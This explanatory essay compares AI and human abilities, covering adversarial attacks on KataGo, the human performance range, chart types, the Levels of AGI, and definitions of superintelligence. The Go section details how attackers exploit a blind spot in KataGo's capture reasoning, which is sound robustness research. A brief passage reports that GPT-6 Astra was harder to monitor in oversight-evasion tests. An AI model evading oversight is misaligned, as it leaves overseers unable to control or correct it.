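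The evidence supports the claim that AI systems are better than any person tested at changing strangers' stated opinions in short typed conversations. This is a much narrower claim than that they are "superhuman at persuasion".

### The Go programs that people can beat

The term "superhuman" can be hard to apply even in a competitive game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo would respond to any position. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against a version stronger than any person, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

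The attacker played Go poorly enough that amateurs could beat it, yet it beat KataGo, which beat professionals. No single rating can describe results like these, which form a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the attacker's trick and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

Players capture stones in Go by filling all the empty points next to them. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explains how to capture stones from the Go program KataGo. The player makes a small, safe group inside KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The player then surrounds the ring and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo plays elsewhere instead of saving the ring, and typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or two before it loses the stones.

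KataGo's creator, David Wu, thinks that the program counts liberties by passing totals from each point to its neighbours. That works for a line of stones, even one with branches, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating, so the program counts the same liberties several times and rates the stones as safe. By Wu's estimate, large rings like this occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so training did little to favour a better method.

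Later work has found the weakness widespread and hard to remove. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other leading programs that are vulnerable, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but further training brought the attacker's win rate back up to 92%.
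- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of training against attackers that were also improving. A new attacker then won 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defence.
- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in which information doesn't have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. Scientific American reports that an attacker won 78% of games against it.

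The last result is evidence that Wu's explanation is incomplete. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these programs learn. They mostly play against copies of themselves, which have the same blind spots and so never exploit them. Most of the new attacks still relied on rings of stones, but one instead got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that programs with such a weakness don't deserve the name. A commenter objected that people needed a computer to find the trick. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get the credit when they win. That is fair, but KataGo is still better than anyone at ordinary Go. It is most accurate to call it superhuman at ordinary play but not efficient, because anyone who knows the trick can predict its mistake.

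### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky thinks machines might pass through the middle levels of the scale in a few months, in which case those levels would hardly matter. All human brains are very similar compared with those of a mouse or a chimpanzee, even though the gap between an average person and Einstein looks enormous to people. If that gap is also easy for engineers to close, a machine that took decades to reach average human ability could pass the best people soon afterwards. Slate Star Codex illustrates an extreme case, in which AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

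Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked at how long machines had taken to move from poor to outstanding human performance. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that this usually took decades. In Go it took more than 30 years, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). The StarCraft figure below is from AI Impacts (2020), the poker figure is from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, and the image recognition figure is from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

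| Skill | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the best human rating (2006) | 49 |
| Checkers | Beginner (about 1956) | About level with the world champion (1994) | 38 |
| Go | Beginner (by 1987) | Better than the top-ranked player (2017) | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | Strong professional | About 20 |
| Limit hold 'em poker | Better than average (1997) | Unbeatable (2015) | 18 |
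| Image recognition (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

Some of the dates are rough. The 1957 chess rating, for example, comes from a chart that gives no source. The measured time also depends on the starting point chosen. In September 2015, no Go program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one.

How long machines take to cross the range of human ability in a skill depends on how fast they improve as well as how wide the range is. Chess programs gained about 2,100 rating points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year, and another 656 by 2020, or 47 a year. They improved at much the same rate after passing the best people. At ten times that rate, they would have gained the first 2,100 points in about five years.

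A better test is to compare the time machines spend within the human range with the time they take to reach it. In chess, the first complete program already played like a beginner, so machines spent almost all the time before 2006 within the range. Image recognition looks more like Yudkowsky's picture, since machines took over 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. But the trained person may not be the best person, so those three years may not cover the full human range.

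Slate Star Codex considers several ways to reconcile the two views. Grace attributes the differences between people to the different harmful mutations they carry. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. Differences between people may therefore be weak evidence of how hard it is to build a better mind. Alexander objects that this doesn't explain why the gap between average people and Einstein looks so large compared with the gap between mice and people.

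Another possibility is that brains evolved for other things and play chess very inefficiently, like a powerful computer doing arithmetic on a calculator built out of Minecraft blocks. A bad player might then be using almost none of the brain's power. This explanation works for chess but not for driving, which relies on the sight and movement that brains evolved for. Yet self-driving cars also seemed to be stuck for years between the worst human drivers and the best.

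The third explanation is that a skill like driving is made up of smaller ones. A machine might have faster reactions than any person but cope badly with ice, and so fall within the human range overall. Alexander finds it suspicious that the average lands there so often. One of his readers gave a good answer, that people only hold contests either side might win, which is why nobody races a computer at adding up a spreadsheet. The games in Grace's histories may therefore be unusually slow cases, and AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games.

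Or the human range could be very wide. If mice scored 10 on some universal scale and chimpanzees 20, an average person might score 100 and Einstein 200. A steadily improving AI would then spend most of its time within the human range. Alexander finds that this explanation fits the data best, but it is less comforting because it implies that evolution produced a huge increase in intelligence in a short time, which suggests that intelligence might be easy to scale up.

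AI has recently crossed the human range in some skills much faster than it did in chess and Go. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2021 system that couldn't match professional debaters. In their own experiments, which began in October 2025, AI beat world champions by text. The leap on the ARC-AGI-3 games took only six months, even if the scoring exaggerated its size. These cases test Yudkowsky's view more closely than chess does, because he was writing about general intelligence and the recent systems are general models. They support his view that machines can cross the human range quickly, but they don't yet show that the range is narrow, because AI as a whole was also improving far faster than chess programs did.

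## Charts of human and machine ability across many skills

A chart comparing humans and machines across many skills has to show abilities as different as chess and folding laundry on one page. People have drawn such charts in four main ways, which differ in how much a system's strengths can vary from skill to skill.

### A ladder from mouse to genius

The simplest chart is a line with minds ranked along it. Yudkowsky describes three versions in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). The everyday version runs from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky's own version puts a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two side by side, and the line continues far to the right of Einstein. The version he argues against evenly spaces a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot, an average human, a college professor and Einstein. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter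 saw Yudkowsky's diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be way off on the right.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar picture in a TED talk quoted by CSER, a research centre on existential risk. Like Yudkowsky, he thought AI could pass through the human range very quickly.

This prediction depends on how minds are spaced along the line, and the line has no unit to determine that spacing. Yudkowsky spaces minds by how similar their brain designs are. Slate Star Codex tries the encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. These numbers can support either drawing, because the step from chimp to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimp by subtraction (5 against 2) but smaller by division (a factor of three against a factor of five).

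The ladder also gives each mind only one position, so it can't show a system that is better than people at arithmetic but worse at laundry.

### Moravec's flooded landscape

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec compares advancing computers to water slowly flooding a landscape of skills. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the high peaks. By his account, the water began to cover the lowlands in the middle of the 20th century, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills, and at that rate it would cover the peaks within another 50 years.

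Moravec drew a single water level because computers are universal machines, which can be programmed for any task if they have enough speed and memory. He therefore estimated the level from computing power. Matching the human retina took about 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put the whole brain at about 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to reach that before 2030. As a check, he used Deep Blue, which played chess with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. This fits the estimate if Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec thought plausible but didn't measure.

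Height in this picture can be read in two ways. In Moravec's text, people are strong on the high ground because those skills long mattered for survival. The physicist Max Tegmark later drew the landscape, and his caption, reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, defines height as difficulty for computers. The two readings agree only if the skills that come most naturally to people are the hardest for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

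The single water level is a bigger problem. If every system floods the same landscape, the one with the higher water covers every skill the other does, so no two systems can have opposite strengths. But AlphaGo, which played Go brilliantly and couldn't hold a conversation, had the opposite strengths to an early chatbot. Drawing a separate landscape for each kind of system would solve this, but then there would be no common map of which skills machines will master next.

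The picture works better for a single kind of system. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) compared rising tides, in which AI improves continuously across many tasks, with crashing waves, in which it jumps abruptly on a few. The study used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, and found mostly rising tides. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. But the study included only tasks that language models could attempt, so it provides little evidence about peaks like locomotion.

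### One spoke per skill

A radar chart shows a separate score for each skill rather than one level for all of them. Each skill has a spoke running out from the centre, a system's score is marked as a point on each spoke, and lines join the points into a shape. The OECD rates AI in nine domains that could serve as the spokes, including language, creativity, vision and the handling of objects.

Many informal drawings of AI are radar charts without labels. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes an exchange between the writer Tomas Pueyo and the data scientist Colin Fraser. Pueyo drew human ability as a circle and AI as an irregular blob that grows until it covers the circle. Fraser replaced the blob with a star whose spikes get longer as AI improves, but the gaps between them remain. He then redrew human ability as a star too.

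People look like a circle only if the chart divides every score by the human score. Dividing by the machine's score would make the machine the circle and people the star. The choice between a blob and a star for AI, however, is a prediction about whether its weak skills will catch up, and neither drawing is based on data. The Algorithmic Bridge gave the ARC-AGI-3 games as an example of a deep gap, but GPT-6 Astra has since closed that gap with the help of a suitable harness, which is some evidence for the blob.

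Radar charts with real numbers can also mislead, because people tend to judge a shape by its area. Doubling every score quadruples the area. The order of the spokes matters as well. For *n* evenly spaced spokes with scores *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the area is

½ × sin(360°/*n*) × (*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + … + *r*ₙ*r*₁),

so each score counts only when multiplied by its neighbours. Suppose a system scores 10 out of 10 on three of six skills and zero on the rest. If its strong skills are next to each other, its shape fills a third of the chart. If they alternate with the weak ones, every product is zero and the shape has no area at all.

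### A diagonal line of parity

On a scatter plot, each skill is a point, with human performance on the horizontal axis and machine performance on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks equal performance, so the machine outperforms people only on the skills above it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports human and AI accuracy on nine sets of questions. The AI was ahead by 19 percentage points on average and by almost 32 on Big-Bench, a broad collection, while people led by 1.7 on Hidden Agenda. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, both scored below 20%. A chart of the gaps alone would hide this shared weakness, but a scatter plot of human against AI accuracy would show it as a point in the bottom left corner.

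A chart comparing humans and machines can be misleading if its axes measure different things. *CogToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about other people's minds, includes a scatter plot on which most tasks lie near the diagonal. On its perception tasks, human experts always agreed, while the models' average accuracy was below 30%. The human axis shows how often two experts gave the same answer, not how often they were right. Two experts can agree on a wrong answer, so a point on the diagonal doesn't quite mean parity.

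Rescaling scores can also make equal gaps look unequal. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) puts human performance at 0 on every test and the first AI system's score at −100. Suppose people score 90 on two tests and a new system scores 85 on both. If the first system scored 30 on one test and 80 on the other, the new system appears at about −8 on one and −50 on the other, although it trails people by five points on each.

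### Six skills on the plot

An invented example shows how the scatter plot works. Testers set 100 tasks for each of six skills, including some tasks too hard for any person, and count the successes. The "best person" column gives the highest human score for each skill, so it probably describes six different people.

| Skill | Median adult | Best person | Calculator | Assistant | All-rounder | Far-ahead system | Best specialised machine |
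|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 20 | 70 | 99 | 90 | 60 | 99 | 99 |
| Chess | 10 | 85 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 99 |
| Image recognition | 60 | 80 | 0 | 75 | 60 | 95 | 90 |
| Conversation | 55 | 80 | 0 | 65 | 55 | 95 | 30 |
| Planning a project | 40 | 80 | 0 | 30 | 45 | 95 | 25 |
| Folding laundry | 65 | 85 | 0 | 5 | 65 | 95 | 50 |

The horizontal axis shows the median adult's ability at each skill, and the vertical axis shows the machine's. The calculator has one point far above the diagonal, at (20, 99), and five on the bottom edge, which is the pattern of narrow AI. The assistant is an intermediate system, with points on both sides of the diagonal. It is ahead of the median adult on four skills, slightly behind at planning, and far behind at laundry, where its point is (65, 5).

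The all-rounder has no point below the diagonal, so it is an AGI if AGI means matching the median adult on every listed skill. The far-ahead system's six points are all well above the diagonal, but this shows only that it beats the median adult. Testing whether it is superhuman on all six skills requires putting the best person's scores on the horizontal axis instead. On that chart, the far-ahead system's points stay above the diagonal, while all six of the all-rounder's fall below it.

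Whether a system counts as narrow, intermediate, general or superhuman AI therefore depends on which regions of the chart its points lie in, and one point in the wrong region can change the label. The choice of skills can also change it. Without planning and laundry, the assistant would be above the line on every skill and would count as general.

### Specialised machines as a second reference

The last column of the table gives a second standard, which can be added to the same plot as an extra mark for each skill. The best specialised machines are ahead of the best person at arithmetic, chess and image recognition, but behind even the median adult at the other three skills. The all-rounder matches or beats the median adult at all six skills, but trails the calculator by 39 points at arithmetic and the chess engine by 89 at chess.

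In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) thinks a system like this shouldn't be called AGI. He imagines a company unveiling a human-level AI that can't multiply 317 by 913, and explaining that most people can't either. He reserves "AGI" for a system that can learn anything any other agent can learn, which would make it a superset of all narrow AIs. If that means matching each specialised machine at its own skill, even the far-ahead system falls short, because the chess engine beats it by four points. This standard is far stricter than most definitions of AGI, and no person comes close to meeting it.

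Specialised machines can keep a lead because, as Moravec notes, a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of one built for the task. Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 for anything else. However, a general system can use a specialised machine rather than compete with it. With a calculator in its harness, the all-rounder would presumably score 99 at arithmetic too.

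### When one profile outranks another

One capability profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every skill and better on at least one. The dominant profile has the higher weighted average whenever every skill has positive weight. If each profile is better on some skill, the ranking depends on the weights, because putting nearly all the weight on one skill gives the higher average to whichever system is better at it.

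The far-ahead system dominates the median adult, the calculator, the assistant and the all-rounder, and the all-rounder dominates the median adult. If the chess engine scores zero on everything but chess, the other ten of the 15 pairs among the six profiles have no definite order. Whether a calculator is better than a person overall, for example, depends on how much weight arithmetic is given.

Changing the weight of a single skill can reverse the ranking of the assistant and the all-rounder. With equal weights, the assistant averages 50.8 and the all-rounder 49.2. If laundry counts double, the assistant falls to 44.3 and the all-rounder rises to 51.4. A hotel and a software company might weight the skills differently and so reasonably disagree about which system is more capable.

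The more skills a chart compares, the less likely it is to give a clear ranking. If strength in one skill were unrelated to strength in another, and there were no ties, the chance that one of two systems was better at all *n* skills would be 2 × (½)ⁿ, or 1 in 32 for six skills and 1 in 512 for ten. If whichever system was better at one skill was always better at the rest, every pair could be ranked. The usefulness of a single scale therefore depends largely on how closely skills are correlated.

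### The dispute over a single scale

Expertium (2025), in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, argues that there is no coherent way to put people and AI on one line, because their abilities don't vary together closely enough. Expertium asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401. The same model could program and write in dozens of languages but took hundreds of hours to finish a Pokémon game, a mix of abilities that no person has.

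In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more generally against reducing intelligence to one number. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Scoring it would require dividing all possible goals and environments into types and deciding how much each type counts. A more elaborate formula could penalise a system heavily for failing at something important, but they argue that another equally plausible formula would always give a very different number. They also reject IQ tests as a shortcut, because even if success on these tests goes with other abilities in humans, the same need not hold for machines.

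In *The shape of AGI* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak drew two cartoons of AI ability. In one, AI performs like a student, then like a professional, then like an expert. In the other, which he thought closer to how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved, a model performs at very different levels on different tasks, even within one field. GPT-4 did well on school exams but lost at tic-tac-toe and failed to recognize that it had lost. Barak expected AI to remain "incomparable" to humans for a long time, with neither dominating in the sense used above, even after AI could do most tasks in most remote jobs better than the median worker.

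Another of Barak's drawings shows five curves that each rise steeply at a different point, while their average climbs gradually. A graph of overall ability can therefore look smooth even when particular skills improve suddenly.

Some of Expertium's readers defended the graphs. One, sam b, reported that a newer model, OpenAI's o3, had written exactly 269 words. He agreed that a single scale describes current systems poorly, but he expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, and he thought one line would describe that change well enough. Expertium disagreed that one line would be enough, even if the change came that fast.

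The best evidence for a single scale is that AI models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated. In 2024, One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* compared ten models' scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test with their ratings based on which answers users preferred. The two measures have little in common, yet their correlation was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

Larger studies use the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that this component captured 79% of the variation among 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75%. The two studies took their scores from the same leaderboard,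 so they are not fully independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual figure for people taking cognitive tests at 40% to 60%.

These figures partly resolve Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection. When scores are closely correlated, most reasonable weightings rank the models in much the same order, so the arbitrary choice of weighting matters less. But a single number still loses some information. Zhu predicted models' scores on four work-related benchmarks from their results on the others. Their average on those other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small gain depended on the prediction method.

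The correlations may also weaken as models become more specialised. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The second figure is based on only four models, so it is weak evidence. Part of the correlation also comes from newer models being better at nearly everything, which a single scale can show.

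A more serious limitation is that these studies compare AI models with one another, not with people. If an earlier version of the assistant had scored exactly half as much on all six skills, the two versions' scores would be perfectly correlated, and one scale would be enough to rank them. But both versions would beat the median adult at arithmetic and chess and trail at planning and laundry, so the scale wouldn't show whether either was above or below human level overall.

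That could change if machines overtake people at every skill. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how long it would be before AI was out of sight of human experts at one skill and "merely far above them" at another. Such a system would still have an uneven profile, but it would beat people at every skill, so every weighting would put it higher on the ladder, though how much higher would depend on the weights.

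## Levels of general AI, up to superintelligence

A named level is another way to summarize an uneven profile. Researchers set a standard, such as the performance of the median skilled adult, and count the tasks on which a system meets it, instead of averaging the system's scores.

The best-known scheme of this kind is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which first appeared in 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed nine existing ideas of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

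1. Judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. An AGI needn't think like a person or be conscious.
2. Measure both generality (how many tasks it can do) and performance (how well it does them).
3. Leave out physical tasks, but include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Count what a system has shown it can do, even if law, cost or public opinion keeps anyone from using it.
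5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to mark than a standard benchmark.
6. Define stages along the way instead of a single finish line, as engineers do with the levels of driving automation.

An AI system's level can depend on whether it is judged by its potential or by realistic use. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator from 2022, at the "Expert" level. But they thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users found it hard to write prompts that produced its best images.

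### The grid

The levels form a grid, with performance down the side and generality across the top. The example systems date from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program that followed typed orders about toy blocks | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
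| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; such a system would be an ASI |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. Most working bookkeepers outscore the invented bookkeeping system described earlier, so it doesn't reach even the Competent level.

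This makes Competent AGI a much higher standard than it sounds. Such a system would have to translate about as well as a typical translator, draft contracts about as well as a typical lawyer, and so on for most cognitive tasks. No single person can do that. The median adult can't translate or draft contracts professionally, yet *From AGI to ASI* equates Competent AGI with median human ability.

The placements are only approximate. Morris and colleagues justified DALL-E 2's rating by saying that it draws better than most people, but this compares it with everyone instead of with people who can draw. Calculators are at level 0 even though they beat everyone at arithmetic, so level 0 shows only that something doesn't count as AI.

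ChatGPT's place on the grid is out of date. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and so rated them Emerging AGI overall. Six months later Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Morris's co-authors, put the models of the time at level 3, but only as narrow AI, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). Mathematics has since become one of the strongest skills of leading models.

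### How many tasks are "most" tasks?

A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on "most" tasks, so an uneven system's rating depends heavily on what "most" means. Suppose one system is at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 60 of 100 tasks and the 20th percentile on the other 40, while a steadier system is at the 55th percentile on all 100.

| Rule | Uneven system | Steady system |
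|---|---|---|
| Highest level reached on more than half of the tasks | 4: Exceptional | 2: Competent |
| Highest level reached on at least 90% of the tasks | 1: Emerging | 2: Competent |
| Level of the average percentile | 2: Competent (67.4) | 2: Competent (55) |

The uneven system can therefore land three levels apart, and the rule decides which of the two systems ranks higher. (The second row assumes that someone at the 20th percentile of skilled adults is at least as good as an unskilled person.)

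Morris and colleagues give different accounts of how many tasks a system must do well to reach a level. They define the levels by performance on most tasks, but later expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, and decline to name a number. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately is enough to show that it is not an AGI at a given level. Read strictly, this means a system must adequately do every task that people can typically do to reach that level.

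The stricter readings seem better for a label containing the word "general". An employer who deployed the uneven system as an Exceptional AGI would find it worse than 80% of skilled workers on 40% of tasks. But many readers would take "most" to mean more than half, so anyone who announces a level should also give the share of tasks on which the system reaches it.

Even that share depends on how testers divide up the work. If they split each of the 40 weak tasks in two, the uneven system is strong on 60 of 140 tasks, or 43%. Under the majority rule, it then drops from level 4 to level 1, though its abilities haven't changed. Morris and colleagues didn't propose a task list, but Google DeepMind has since divided cognition into ten faculties that could supply one.

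Legg has described a tougher test. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* outlines his scale, which runs from minimal AGI, able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, through full AGI, which extends to exceptional achievements like new scientific theories, to ASI. In his test, a system must first succeed at all the typical tasks. Teams of people with full access to it then spend months looking for something it can't do. The uneven system would fail at the first stage. The search would also catch weaknesses like KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, which ordinary games rarely exposed.

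### Skill, autonomy and roles

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a second scale, because how capable a system is and how much people let it do alone are separate matters. At level 0 people work without AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker, that handles routine parts of a task. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising documents. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 it leads the work while a person guides it or takes on smaller parts, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

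Greater capability makes higher autonomy workable, but people still choose how much to allow. A driving instructor may want a car with no automation, however good self-driving cars become. The capability needed for a given role also depends on whether the system is narrow or general. Morris and colleagues expected that a narrow system would usually need to be Expert to make a good consultant, but that an Emerging AGI might be enough, because a general system can be much better at a particular task than its overall level suggests.

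Morris and colleagues thought full autonomy would probably require at least Exceptional AGI, but companies are already pursuing it before reaching that level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Morris and colleagues also expect a fully autonomous system to act as people intend without constant supervision, which a demonstration can't establish. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

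OpenAI's five stages of AI, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, combine capability and autonomy in one list. The first stage is chatbots. The second is "reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools. The third is agents, which can act for a user over several days. The fourth is "innovators", which help to invent things, and the fifth is "organizations", which can do the work of a whole company. At the time, OpenAI put itself at the first stage and close to the second.

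These stages describe jobs, so they are easier to picture than percentiles, but they don't measure how well a system does the job. A system that books the wrong flights still counts as an agent. The order is also doubtful. AlphaFold has helped scientists make discoveries, which is an innovator's work, yet it can't hold a conversation. And a reasoner can become an agent by gaining tools and permission to use them, without getting any better at reasoning.

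### Beyond the best individual

An ASI on the Levels of AGI grid has to beat every individual at a wide range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg also co-wrote, sets a much higher standard. Its ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It must do this in virtually all areas of human activity and at least ten times as fast. For a group of 20,000 experts, that means doing better in one year than people could with 200,000 person-years of work.

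The imagined experts may use only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without a limit like this, the standard would keep rising as better tools made people more capable. In the extreme case, the experts could match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it for the answer.

There is an enormous gap between this standard and an AGI at the median human level. A system in that gap could match human experts across a broad range of tasks without surpassing them. *From AGI to ASI* describes such a system as arguably a form of superintelligence too, but doesn't give it its own tier. It would be an Expert AGI on the Levels of AGI grid, or an Exceptional AGI if it matched the top 1%.

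Such a system would be unlike any person even without any superhuman skill, since nobody is an expert in law, medicine, chemistry and software at once. Morris and colleagues associate Expert AGI with job losses and economic disruption as machines become able to replace people in one industry after another. Two tiers are enough for a paper on how AI might progress from AGI to ASI, but they leave out the levels that matter most to someone worried about employment.

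*From AGI to ASI* also considers and rejects a different definition of ASI, which it calls "human obsolescence". By this definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with help from a large group of people. Human advice no longer improves an efficient chess program, and the definition extends this idea to all tasks at once. Its advantage is that researchers could test it one task at a time, by comparing how the machine performs with and without helpers.

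One reason to reject it is that the standard may be far too high. People working with an AI might still improve its work long after it had outperformed any group of unaided experts. The name is also misleading, because people would still have to direct an ASI towards results they find worthwhile, even if they could no longer improve its work.

### Faster, more numerous or smarter

A system could outperform people in several ways. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms:

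- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a brain, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. It does best on problems that divide into parts.
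- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than other animals.

Bostrom thinks that any of these could eventually build the other two, so the distinction matters most early on.

The ten-year test in *From AGI to ASI* directly requires only that a system be fast and outperform a large group. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies, so an expert-level system might pass if enough fast copies worked well together. This is easier for computers than for people, because a program can be copied with everything it has learned, and the copies can share new experience almost at once. But more copies don't make any one of them smarter, and some problems may need an idea that no expert-level mind would have.

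Ben Goertzel's experience with Astra is a modest example of an advantage in speed. Musser reports that Goertzel finds the model does only what he could do himself, but faster. Goertzel thinks it still lacks a creative spark.

Any ASI would have limits. *From AGI to ASI* lists some from physics, such as the speed of light, and others from logic and mathematics. A more practical limit is that many experiments take a fixed amount of time. A mind running 10,000 times as fast as a doctor's would still have to wait five years to learn how many patients survive five years, unless it could simulate them accurately.

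### The theoretical limit

The top tier in *From AGI to ASI* is universal AI, the best possible agent according to a measure that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2007. The measure scores an agent by its average success in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

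- *π* is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action given everything it has seen and done so far.
- *μ* is an environment. It determines what the agent observes after each action and how much reward it receives, so it includes the task as well as the surroundings.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards limited so that the total is never more than 1.
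- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's resulting score.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent therefore gains 1,024 times as much from perfect success in the simpler one. The "no free lunch" theorem doesn't apply here because it weights all possible problems equally.

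Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It begins by treating every environment in *E* as a possible description of its world and assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones. It updates these probabilities as observations come in, and always chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward. It explores when the information is likely to increase later reward, and stops once it has enough information.

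AIXI has the highest average score, but a more specialised program could still beat it on a particular benchmark. It is therefore doubtful, even in theory, that one capability profile can dominate all others.

No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. Finding *K*(*μ*) requires showing that no shorter program simulates the same environment. Running all the shorter programs would not settle this, because some will run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually finish and which will run forever. A searcher can therefore never rule out a shorter program that is still running. AIXI has the same problem because it needs these weights for every possible environment.

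Programs can approximate AIXI, and some are guaranteed to get closer to it with more computing power. The simplest would need enormously more computing power for each small improvement, and even the better ones remain impractical. The complexity of an environment also depends on the programming language used to describe it. Changing the language alters the length of each description by at most a fixed number of bits. This makes little difference to very complex environments, but it can change how the simple ones, which carry most of the weight, are ranked by complexity.

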